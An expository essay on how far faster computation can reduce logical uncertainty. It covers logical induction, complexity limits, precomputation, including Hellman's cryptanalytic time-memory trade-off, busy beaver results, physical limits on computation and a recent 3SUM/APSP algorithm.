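# Can faster reasoning remove logical uncertainty? What speed settles and what missing knowledge still limits

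## Two kinds of uncertainty and the dispute about speed

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, such as the output of a known program. Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about how the world is, which only observation or testimony can reduce. A reasoner, human or machine, that thought much faster could work out some of what it doesn't know. The rest would stay unknown at any speed, and people disagree about how much falls into this second group.

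*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the distinction with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs but can't say what it will output. The input may have come from a coin toss that the observer didn't see, or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and the observer hasn't done the calculation. However long the observer thinks, someone has to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but the observer can become certain about the digit by calculation alone.

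A reasoner with no logical uncertainty would be logically omniscient, meaning that it would know every logical consequence of what it knows. It could still be uncertain about the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an imaginary player, Alexei, who can hold an entire video game in his head. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows which button presses will produce which pictures. Emmy, the paper's other character, lives inside the world she is trying to understand, so she has to be smaller than it and can't store even one complete and accurate model of it. Every actual reasoner is in Emmy's position, and thinking faster would not make it large enough to store such a model.

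### Why probability theory leaves no room for logical uncertainty

Ordinary probability allows a probability of a half for a coin toss, but not for the parity of a digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues give a short argument for this. Suppose it is true that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then the claim follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2, which means completely sure. If the claim is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that the claim must have probability 0. Someone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of about one in ten, but the laws of probability don't allow that.

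The same problem extends beyond digits to every theorem. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) explains that a coherent set of probabilities gives equivalent statements equal probability. Every provable statement is equivalent to a trivial truth, so every theorem gets probability 1 from the start. Mathematicians, by contrast, start out uncertain. Before testing a large number N for divisibility, they can reasonably guess that it is prime with probability about 1/ln N (roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number), and they revise that guess after thinking a bit longer.

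Scientists face logical uncertainty too. To judge a hypothesis by some evidence, a reasoner needs to know how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki entry on an online forum about rationality, points out that this requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. For example, a physicist who can't derive a theory's predictions can't tell whether a measurement counts against it.

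The statistician I. J. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, had already met this problem with the millionth figure of pi. He thought it natural, at least for betting purposes, to give a 7 there a probability of about 1/10, but he admitted that his own theory ruled this out. He therefore weakened an axiom so that equivalent propositions must get equal probabilities only once "you have seen that" they are equivalent. A set of beliefs with a hidden contradiction then becomes unreasonable only when its owner finds the contradiction. Good didn't regard the matter as purely academic, since chess players and applied mathematicians often save time by assuming that a very probable theorem is true.

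The time that reasoning takes also bothered the statistician L. J. Savage in 1967. Someone who bets on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory of personal probability, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that year that the difficulty was entirely general, and he proposed requiring Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't determine what probabilities to hold before then. They propose the logical inductor, a reasoner that assigns probabilities so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a bounded amount.

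Savage wanted a theory that suited a slow thinker, and Good and Hacking each changed the rules to get one. Another option is to keep the theory and speed up the thinker. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that standard Bayesianism treats everything as instantly accessible. A fast enough reasoner would come closer to making that true, but it probably couldn't make it entirely true. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) uses computable analysis to prove that there are no computable finitely additive probability measures. A faster machine computes the same functions sooner, so if no program can compute the ideal, more speed won't produce it. Still, a reasoner that falls short of the ideal could have very little left to work out about the questions people actually ask.

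### The two claims

A good deal of the disagreement comes from shifts in what "faster" means. Here, a speed-up by a factor of S means that the reasoner performs the same steps S times as fast, with its data and methods unchanged. At S = 1,000,000, a year of thinking takes about 32 seconds. The reasoner gets no extra documents, sensors or algorithms from outside, but if it invents a better algorithm by thinking, that counts as a result of the thinking. Real computers often get faster and better informed at the same time, so gains from new information are easily mistaken for gains from speed.

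The *precomputation claim* is that a reasoner with a large enough S can work out and store answers before anyone asks the questions, and so have little logical uncertainty left. Good came close to this idea in 1950, when he wrote that one could in theory build up one's beliefs by reasoning, without collecting any empirical information. One could work out in advance how probable E is given H, for every H that might turn up. In practice this would take too long, so people wait until H has happened before doing the calculation. A big enough speed-up might remove the reason for waiting, but the reasoner would still need to find out whether H has happened.

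Niche knowledge consists of specialised facts that few people or records hold and that do not follow from general knowledge. The *niche-knowledge claim* is that no value of S will supply such facts, because they are not consequences of what the reasoner already knows. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on why even a superintelligence couldn't answer every question, makes a broader version of the point. It accepts that such a mind would be much better than people at proving theorems and designing experiments, but argues that it would still lack access to some things, such as what a market will do or what somebody will decide next year.

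Strictly, the two claims don't conflict, because one is about logical uncertainty and the other is about empirical uncertainty. The disagreement is over how many questions belong to each. A question is compute-limited if what the reasoner already has implies the answer but the reasoner hasn't worked it out, and information-limited if what the reasoner has doesn't settle the answer, however long the reasoner thinks. An optimist about speed suspects that many questions that seem information-limited are really compute-limited. On this view, existing scientific data may already determine laws of physics or methods of engineering that nobody has derived, much as better methods of predicting how proteins fold turned out to be possible with data people already had. This seems most plausible for general laws, where thousands of old observations bear on the same answer, and much less plausible for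 the state of one particular boiler, where perhaps none do.

Missing facts also differ in what it would take to get them:

- **Recorded but unseen.** The fact sits in an archive, a private database or somebody's notebook. The reasoner needs access, and once it has access, speed is a great help with the reading.
- **Known to people but unwritten.** Somebody has to ask, and the person who knows has to be willing to answer. They also have to be able to, which isn't guaranteed, because some of what skilled people know is tacit and they can't fully put it into words.
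- **Not yet measured.** Nobody knows. Someone has to go and look or run a test, and the test takes as long as it takes.

### Sorting the parts of one question

Most practical questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an engineer asks whether an old steel bridge will carry a 10-tonne load. To keep the calculation short, we assume that the whole load rests at the middle of a single 12-metre girder supported at its ends, and we ignore the bridge's own weight and the usual safety margins.

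Ten tonnes weigh about 100 kilonewtons. The bending moment at the middle of the girder is the load times the span divided by four, or 100 × 12 / 4 = 300 kilonewton-metres. Dividing this by the section modulus, which measures how well the girder's shape resists bending, gives the stress in the steel. If the section modulus in the original drawings is 2,000 cubic centimetres, the stress is 150 megapascals. The girder holds if the steel starts to give way at 230 megapascals.

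All of this is compute-limited for a reasoner that has the drawings and the strength of the steel. A real assessment would involve many girders, loads in many positions and decades of fatigue, so a large S would save a lot of time. The reasoner could also do the work before the engineer calls. It could calculate that the stress reaches 230 megapascals when the section modulus falls to about 1,300 cubic centimetres, so the girder holds as long as the modulus stays above roughly 65 per cent of its original value. It could store the corresponding threshold for every span and grade of steel, which would be a version of Good's list of probabilities given H for bridges.

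The reasoner doesn't have the H. The drawings may exist only on paper in a council basement, where the reasoner can't see them. A retired foreman may remember that a lorry hit the girder in the 1970s and that the crew welded a plate over the damage without filing a report. Perhaps nobody has measured the rust under the deck. Calculations about girders in general can't show whether this one has lost 10 per cent of its section modulus or 40 per cent, which would make it fail.

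The reasoner can still use the age of the bridge, the local climate and typical rates of corrosion to estimate the chance that the girder holds, which might come to 80 per cent. Reaching that figure takes computation, possibly a great deal, and a hurried reasoner might have stopped at 60. But once the reasoner has worked out everything its data imply, more thinking won't change the estimate. So a single question can have a compute-limited part, the distance from 60 to 80, and an information-limited part, the doubt that remains at 80.

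Precomputation also helps with the remaining uncertainty, because it shows which missing fact is worth learning. If the girder is nearly intact, the exact grade of steel hardly matters, since any steel that can withstand somewhat more than 150 megapascals will do. The engineer should therefore measure the rust first, which still means sending someone under the bridge with a gauge.

### Whether the line is sharp

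One philosophical objection to this sorting comes from W. V. Quine, who argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that no sharp boundary separates statements that are true by virtue of meaning from statements that are true by virtue of fact. In his view, experience tests our beliefs as a connected web, and in principle it could lead people to revise even their logic. If Quine is right, "what follows from the data alone" isn't a clean category. The bridge example gives the objection some support, because the stress formula assumes that steel springs back after bending, which people learned by bending steel. Even knowing the digit of pi depends partly on experience, since anyone who reads it off a screen is trusting that the chip computed it correctly.

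The dispute about speed can leave Quine's argument about meaning and fact unresolved, because it needs only a line between questions that a particular reasoner could settle by further reasoning and questions that it couldn't. That line is fixed once we specify the reasoner's rules of inference and its data, including its general beliefs about steel and chips. More reasoning would settle the digit of pi, since there is one possible answer and every correct calculation arrives at it. It would not settle the extent of the rust, because several conditions of the girder fit all the data and would still fit after unlimited computation. Only a measurement could rule any of them out. New data can move the line. If the reasoner is given a written account of the foreman's story, for example, it can calculate the effect of the welded plate.

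The reply doesn't provide a way to tell, before anyone has done the reasoning, whether a question is limited by compute or by missing knowledge. Even a compute-limited question may be out of reach. LessWrong's entry gives the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros), and notes that a finite amount of computation would settle it. Yuan writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has the resources to compute that digit in a reasonable time. A finite computation could take an afternoon or longer than the sun will last, and the precomputation claim depends on how many of the questions that matter can be computed quickly.

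## Complexity theory: how much a speed-up settles

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to answer a question grows as the question gets bigger. How quickly a reasoner can compute an answer depends on this growth. A method's running time, T(n), is the number of steps it takes on a question of size n, where n might be the number of towns on a map or yes-or-no choices in a plan.

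Suppose a reasoner has one day to answer and can handle questions up to size n in that day. After a speed-up by a factor of S it can take S times as many steps before the deadline, so its new limit n′ satisfies T(n′) = S × T(n). With S at a million and an old limit of 50, the limits move like this:

| Running time | Effect of a million-fold speed-up | A limit of 50 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| n | multiplies the limit by 1,000,000 | 50,000,000 |
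| n² | multiplies it by 1,000 | 50,000 |
| n³ | multiplies it by 100 | 5,000 |
| 2ⁿ | adds about 20 | about 70 |
| n! (every order of n things) | adds 3 at this size | 53 |

The 20 in the fourth row is the base-2 logarithm of a million (19.9), rounded. Each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the work, so about twenty extra choices use up the whole speed-up.

Suppose an inspector lists 50 possible defects in the old steel bridge, each present or absent, and the reasoner has to find out whether any combination would bring the bridge down. Checking all 2⁵⁰ combinations at a billion per second takes 13 days. A reasoner a million times faster finishes in about a second, and in 13 days it can check every combination of 70 defects. A list of 100 defects would still take it 40 million years.

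Most defects in a bridge have nothing to do with each other, so engineers can skip nearly all the combinations when they check it. SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a set of yes-or-no choices that meets a list of conditions, can often handle industrial problems with thousands of choices, although their running time on the worst problems is exponential. So speed may still help with ordinary questions even when the worst case is exponential. But anyone who expects speed to remove most logical uncertainty is assuming that ordinary questions have this kind of helpful structure, and we can't tell from the growth rates alone whether they do.

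### Working out the answers in advance

Precomputation uses storage to save time, but a complete table of answers soon becomes too large. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, different questions 100 bits long, and 100 bits is only twelve characters of plain text. Storage might not be the main obstacle at that length, since a table that used one carbon atom per entry would weigh about 25 tonnes. But filling it at 10¹⁵ entries per second would take 40 million years, the same as the hundred defects. A table for 200-bit questions would have ten billion entries for every atom in the Earth.

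A reasoner can also do part of the work in advance, store the results, and finish later. *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) shows how to do this for code-breaking. An attacker wants to know which of N possible keys encrypted a message. Trying every key when the message arrives takes N steps and almost no memory. Encrypting a standard piece of text under every key beforehand and storing the results takes N entries of memory, but then each break needs only one look-up. Hellman's method uses about N^(2/3) entries and N^(2/3) steps per break, after N steps of preparation. With a million keys, that is about 10,000 entries and 10,000 steps per break.

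The method goes as follows:

1. The attacker picks a block of text that the target will probably encrypt at some point, such as eight blank spaces. For any key K, the attacker can encrypt this block and trim the result to the length of a key. Call the outcome f(K). It looks random, but because it has the right length it can serve as the next key.
2. Starting from a random key, the attacker applies f again and again to get a chain of t steps. The attacker builds m such chains and keeps only the first and last key of each one, sorted by the last.
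3. Later, the attacker intercepts the standard block encrypted under an unknown key K. Trimming it gives f(K). If f(K) is the last key of a stored chain, K is probably the key just before it, so the attacker returns to the start of that chain and recomputes it up to that point.
4. If f(K) matches no chain ending, the attacker applies f once more and looks again. A match now would put K two places before the end. After t attempts the attacker has either found the key or learned that this table doesn't contain it.

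Sometimes two chains reach the same key and are identical from there on, which wastes space. Hellman proved that a table of m chains of t steps wastes little space this way as long as m × t² is no larger than N, the number of keys. For a million keys, this allows 100 chains of 100 steps. One table then covers at most 1 per cent of the keys, so the attacker makes 100 tables, each with its own way of trimming. The tables still miss some keys. When Hellman tried the method on a cipher cut down to 1,024 keys, 20 small tables covered 81.3 per cent of them.

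The full-sized target was the Data Encryption Standard, then the American standard cipher, with about 7 × 10¹⁶ keys. Hellman estimated that a $4 million machine could do the preparation in about a year and then break 100 keys a day for roughly $10 each, compared with $5,000 each by trying every key afresh. Oechslin, in *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, later halved the number of calculations that each break needs.

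Preparation takes as many steps as trying every key once, so it is worthwhile only when many similar questions follow. The attacker must also know what those questions will look like. Some systems mix each block of a message with the blocks before it, and Hellman pointed out that an attacker who merely knows some of the text then can't use the tables, although trying every key still works. Designers of password systems rely on the same weakness when they add a random string, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it. A table for one salt is useless for another. Even an attacker who knows exactly how the scrambling works and has years to prepare can't know the salt before the user signs up, because the computer hasn't picked it yet.

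Precomputation has done very well in board games. To build chess endgame tables, programmers start with every position in which one side is checkmated, mark the positions from which a player can force one of those, and keep working back a move at a time until nothing changes. By 2018 they had covered every ending with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings. The tables hold about 420 trillion positions in roughly 18 terabytes, and a program that uses them plays these endings perfectly without any search. But adding the seventh piece multiplied the number of positions by about a hundred, and a full game starts with 32 pieces.

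Checkers has around 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta, who had started work on the game in 1989, announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They showed this without tabulating every position. They stored the results for all positions with ten pieces or fewer, some 39 trillion, and searched forward from the opening until the lines of play that mattered reached stored positions. The search was manageable partly because proving that a player can hold the draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

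These projects succeeded because the questions were few or predictable. The number of seven-piece endings is limited, and every game of checkers begins from the same position. Stored thresholds for steel girders would also work, because spans and grades of steel come in a limited range. A table with an entry for every possible pattern of rust would be far too large, and nobody could predict which entries the engineer would need.

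### Why no time budget is enough

However large a speed-up is, it leaves unanswered some questions that a program could answer with more time. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. In its modern form, the theorem concerns two time budgets, f(n) and g(n), where g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n) and a program can count out g(n) steps without overrunning. Some program can then always answer a certain yes-or-no question within about g(n) steps, but no program can always answer it within f(n) steps, or within any fixed multiple of f(n). For example, some questions can be answered in n³ steps but not in n² steps, nor in a million times n².

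The proof constructs such a question out of programs. For budgets of n² and n³ steps, where n is the length of the whole input, it uses a program D. The input to D is the text of some program P, followed by any amount of blank padding. D runs P on that same input and stops after n³ steps of its own work. If P has answered by then, D gives the opposite answer. If P hasn't finished, D answers "no".

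D never takes more than n³ steps. Suppose a faster program, F, gave the same answers as D on every input and never took more than c × n² steps, for some fixed number c. Consider what D does when its input is the text of F followed by a lot of padding. D needs extra steps to simulate F, but for a long enough input n³ is larger than c × n² plus those extra steps, so D finishes the simulation and gives the opposite of F's answer. This contradicts the assumption that the two always agree, so F can't exist.

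A speed-up by a factor of S makes c larger by the same factor. The input must then be longer before D makes F fail, somewhat more than a million times longer if S is a million, but no such speed-up prevents the failure. A program can store a table of right answers for any finite list of inputs, but it will still fail on some inputs outside the list.

D's question is artificial, but the theorem also has consequences for more natural ones. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given chess position, on an n by n board with correspondingly more pieces, is as hard as any question that takes exponential time. The time hierarchy theorem therefore implies that no method for deciding this has a running time of n², n³ or any other fixed power of n. This limit doesn't apply to ordinary chess on 64 squares, because it has finitely many positions and one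 enormous table could in principle cover them all.

### Questions that no program settles

Without a time limit, the same trick yields questions that no program can answer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell correctly, for every program and input, whether the run will eventually stop. If such a program existed, another program could use it to predict its own run and then do the opposite, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and looping forever if the prediction is "stops". (Reasoners that try to predict themselves run into a version of this problem, which comes up with logical induction.) If a program does halt, a faster computer finds out sooner. If it never halts, watching it run never proves this, and someone has to find an argument.

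Busy beaver numbers measure how quickly this becomes difficult. A Turing machine is a very simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a short table of rules, and its number of "states" measures how long the table is. The busy beaver number S(n), which is unrelated to the speed-up S, is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols can take on an initially blank tape before halting. Knowing S(n) would be like having a very compact precomputed table, because any n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will run forever. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

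The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers proved in 2024 that the fifth is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning machine in 1989, and an ordinary computer can run it to the end in well under a second. Proving that every five-state machine still running after that many steps never stops took another 35 years. There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state machines. After discarding duplicates and machines that differ only in rules they never use, the collaboration had 181,385,789 left. General-purpose programs settled nearly all of these, but 13 needed individual proofs.

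One of the 13, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. Even a million-fold speed-up would not have brought direct simulation anywhere near that pattern. The collaborators succeeded by finding shortcuts and proving them valid. A contributor who goes by mxdys put the whole argument into Coq, a program that checks proofs, and Coq can now check it in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the collaboration's monthly digest, records that Marcelo Fornet began translating the proof into a second checker, Lean, with the AI model Claude in July 2026, and that the translation was complete later that month.

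The sixth value, S(6), remains unknown. In 2022 researchers found a lower limit so large that, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), the cosmos doesn't have enough atoms to carve its digits into. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists a far larger record from June 2025, which can be described with three towers of exponents. The first is a tower of about eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. The second contains as many tens as the value of the first, and the third contains as many tens as the value of the second. Some six-state machine runs for about as many steps as the value of the third tower and then halts. Researchers know this because they proved rules that let them skip almost the entire run. Even if they were told S(6), they could not use it to decide which other six-state machines halt, because no computer could run the machines for that long.

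By 30 October 2026 the collaboration had reduced the unsolved six-state machines to 608, counting equivalent ones once. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of September's progress to AI solvers. A machine called Antihydra is among the hardest that remain. It starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces x by 3x/2 if x is even and by (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. It halts only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Treating odd and even as coin tosses, Blanchard and colleagues estimate the chance of this at less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, but nobody knows how to prove that it won't happen.

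No one has proved whether Antihydra halts, but a reasoner that only wants to bet on the answer can be practically sure of it, provided that the coin-toss model is sound. Blanchard and colleagues warn that similar models have led to confident predictions that turned out wrong. The outcome is much less certain for another six-state machine, which they estimate has a 3/5 chance of running forever and a 2/5 chance of halting. Whether it halts depends only on a table of twelve rules that anyone can read, but no one has computed the answer yet.

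They also predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). This is partly a joke, because Allen Brady wrongly made the same prediction about S(5) in 1990. Larger machines present a firmer obstacle. A program can search through all the consequences of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, ZFC can't prove that it does. Yedidia and Aaronson, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a 7,910-state machine that ZFC likewise can't prove runs forever. According to BusyBeaverWiki, a Twitter user reduced the number of states to 256 in September 2026, starting from a 387-state machine found using the AI model GPT-6 Astra, and a formal check was under way.

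A reasoner that accepts only ZFC can't settle whether such a machine halts by computing faster, because the answer doesn't follow from the ZFC axioms. Measurement wouldn't settle it either. The reasoner would need a new axiom and some reason to believe it. This third kind of obstacle seems to be rare among the questions people ask in practice.

A proof can also show that a program never halts, which running the program cannot show. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia described a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore prove that this machine never halts.

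### Physical ceilings

Physics limits how large S can be. *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), by the physicist Seth Lloyd, calculates this limit from quantum mechanics. A system needs a minimum time to change from one state to a fully distinguishable one, and the more energy it has, the shorter this time is. A computer with energy E can make at most 2E/(πħ) such changes per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, it would have about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (by E = mc²) and could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. In a volume of one litre, it could hold about 10³¹ bits. It would also be at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, so these figures are theoretical upper limits.

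A large supercomputer performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, so Lloyd's computer would be around 5 × 10³² times faster. For questions with a running time of 2ⁿ, that speed-up raises the largest n solvable in a given time by only about 109. Even at one operation per key, Lloyd's computer would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years to try every 256-bit key. Finding the googolth digit of pi would take it at least 6 × 10⁴¹ years, because the known methods need roughly a googol steps or more. In a later paper, Lloyd estimated that the whole observable universe could have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Counting through all the combinations of 400 yes-or-no choices would take more operations than that.

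Much of the machine's power would also come from doing many things at once. Dividing its operations per second by its number of bits gives about 10¹⁹ changes per second for each bit, billions of times faster than the clock of a present-day processor. A calculation can't be spread across the whole litre if each step needs the result of the one before. Hellman noted the same restriction for the code-breaking tables, where extra processors can't speed up the successive steps of a single chain. Skelet #1 would reach its repeating pattern in ten seconds at the full 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second, but would take more than 10²⁴ years at 10¹⁹ steps per second. A thinker whose thoughts depend on one another would probably run closer to the slower rate.

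### Better methods and the hardness people assumed

All this arithmetic assumes a fixed method, and a better method can help far more than a faster machine. Suppose a reasoner has to pick some of n weights so that they add up to an exact target. Trying every selection takes 2ⁿ steps. The reasoner can instead split the weights into two halves, list the possible totals of each half, and look for a pair of totals, one from each list, that adds up to the target. This takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. If the reasoner could handle 50 weights by trying every selection, a million-fold speed-up raises the limit to 70, while the better method raises it to about 100, as long as there is memory for 10¹⁵ totals. Discovering such a method takes only thinking, with no new observations, so a faster reasoner can do more of the work needed to find one.

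For some problems, computer scientists had come to think there was hardly any room left for discoveries like this. One is 3SUM, which asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Another is all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), which asks for the shortest route between every two of n places and takes about n³ steps by the classical methods. Decades of effort had produced only savings too small to lower either exponent, so researchers adopted the working hypotheses that no method could bring the exponent below 2 for 3SUM or below 3 for APSP.

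In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses by solving 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995. The core of the algorithm came from Claude. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard, and the model, working without human input, found a faster way to solve that problem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the result, and Claude checked the main theorems in Lean.

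The method starts by turning 3SUM and APSP into a question about multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers, in which only some entries of the product matter. Computing every entry is wasteful, and computing the wanted ones separately is also slow. In 1982, Don Coppersmith published a fast way to multiply such tables, which repeatedly splits the job into smaller jobs, forming a tree. The new algorithm skips every branch that leads only to unwanted entries, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams prove that it skips enough branches to lower the exponent. They had tried similar approaches with other multiplication formulas and failed. This was a pure case of logical uncertainty, because the essential ingredients had been in print for over forty years and nobody had worked out the result.

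The practical gain is close to nothing for now. The new method for 3SUM saves a factor of n^0.0008, and n would have to be about 10³⁷⁶ before that factor reached 2. The hidden constants, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous, push the break-even point even higher. The two researchers expect better exponents, and the history of algorithms offers some support for this, but a delivery company planning routes today has no use for the result.

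They also derive a new trade-off between preparation time and answering time. Suppose there are N shopping lists and N shops, with D products in all, and someone may ask whether a particular shop stocks anything on a particular list. The two obvious approaches were to work out all N² answers beforehand or to compare the list with the shop's stock when asked, which takes about D steps. For small enough D, the new method needs fewer than N² steps of preparation, too few even to write down every answer, and then answers each question in about D^0.437 steps. Precomputation can therefore speed up answers without working them all out in advance, although the gains here are again mostly theoretical.

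People who doubt what speed can do sometimes argue that a problem needs n³ or 2ⁿ steps, so a faster reasoner will gain little. After October 2026, it matters whether anyone has proved that those steps are necessary. The limits on the halting problem and on n-by-n chess are theorems, and no new algorithm will overturn them. The hypotheses about 3SUM and APSP rested on failed attempts to find faster methods, and those attempts were less independent than they looked. Vassilevska Williams and Williams had proved, in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, that either APSP and a whole group of related problems all have methods with an exponent below 3, or none of them does. While no one had found such a method, each failure seemed to be evidence that the whole group was hard. The same proofs now turn a fast method for one problem in the group into fast methods for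 the others.

Other assumptions have not been refuted. The strong exponential time hypothesis is, roughly, that no method of finding an assignment that makes a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables true takes substantially fewer than 2ⁿ steps in the worst case. Alman and Vassilevska Williams give a reason to think that this problem differs from 3SUM. For 3SUM, researchers already knew how to write a certificate for the answer "no" that a computer can check in about n^1.5 steps, well below the supposed minimum for finding the answer. Nobody knows a comparably short certificate showing that a formula has no solution. This is a reasonable basis for more confidence in the hypothesis, but it is not a proof, and an argument from this kind of hardness can establish only that no faster method is known.

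For some problems, the refutation removed the evidence that they are hard without supplying a faster method. Deciding whether any three of n points in a plane lie on one line is at least as hard as 3SUM, which used to explain why no one had solved this problem in fewer than n² steps. No one has done so yet, but the link to 3SUM no longer explains why.

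## Logical induction and reasoners that predict reasoners

For years, researchers relied on the unproven hypothesis that no method for 3SUM has an exponent below 2. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted it in October 2026. Anyone who acts on unproven statements has to decide how confident to be in them. Even a much faster reasoner would have to decide this, because it would always have statements left to check. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven statements and improve those probabilities with more thinking.

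### Probabilities as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as a stock market. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 98 per cent, anyone may buy or sell a Goldbach share for 98 cents. The reasoner publishes new prices each day, while a slow deductive process outputs theorems. On day n, it might list every statement that can be proved from the axioms of arithmetic in at most n characters.

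The traders are computer programs. On day n, a trader takes all the prices up to and including that day's as input and places its orders. Its running time must be polynomial in n, so it may take n³ steps on day n, for instance, but not 2ⁿ. The usual betting argument for the laws of probability puts no such limit on the bookmaker. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, that a bookmaker can then take the reasoner's money by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Only a logically omniscient reasoner would be safe from every bookmaker, whereas a logical inductor has to be safe only from those that work in polynomial time.

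Suppose the reasoner leaves "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 100, the trader has risked $50 and then makes 50 cents on every later purchase without further risk. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every way of marking sentences true or false that doesn't contradict the theorems issued so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

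A trader can profit without knowing whether any particular sentence is true. Suppose arithmetic proves that at least one of two sentences is true but settles neither, and a share in each pays $1 if its sentence is true. If the shares cost 20 and 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10. A very simple program can look for mispricings like this, and the market has to correct them or keep losing money.

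### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets this standard. It works through a list of all polynomial-time traders and adds one to a pool each day. For each trader it enters a copy with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on, and it scales back any order that could lose more than that copy's budget. It then divides the orders of the kth trader's b-dollar copy by 2^(k+b), so the whole pool can never lose more than $2. But if any trader could make unlimited profits, the pool could too, since a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited.

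The algorithm now needs prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. It chooses them by looking at the pool's orders, which themselves depend on the prices. One rule for adjusting prices is to raise the price of whatever the pool would buy and lower the price of whatever it would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues require every trader's orders to change without sudden jumps as prices change, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the pool buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't gain.

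To find such prices approximately, the algorithm tries lists of prices one after another until it finds one where the pool can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. The pool can then gain at most 50 cents on the first day and 25 on the second, and its total gain never reaches a dollar. So neither the pool nor any trader in it can make unlimited profits.

### What the criterion guarantees

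Pₙ(φ) is the price of sentence φ on day n. For every φ, Pₙ(φ) approaches a limit, P∞(φ), as n grows. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

The limits are also coherent, meaning that together they obey the laws of probability. P∞(φ) is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute, and if φ implies ψ, then P∞(φ) ≤ P∞(ψ). Good and Hacking relaxed this rule for a reasoner who is still thinking. When the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, P∞(φ) lies strictly between 0 and 1, so even unlimited computation leaves the inductor uncertain about φ.

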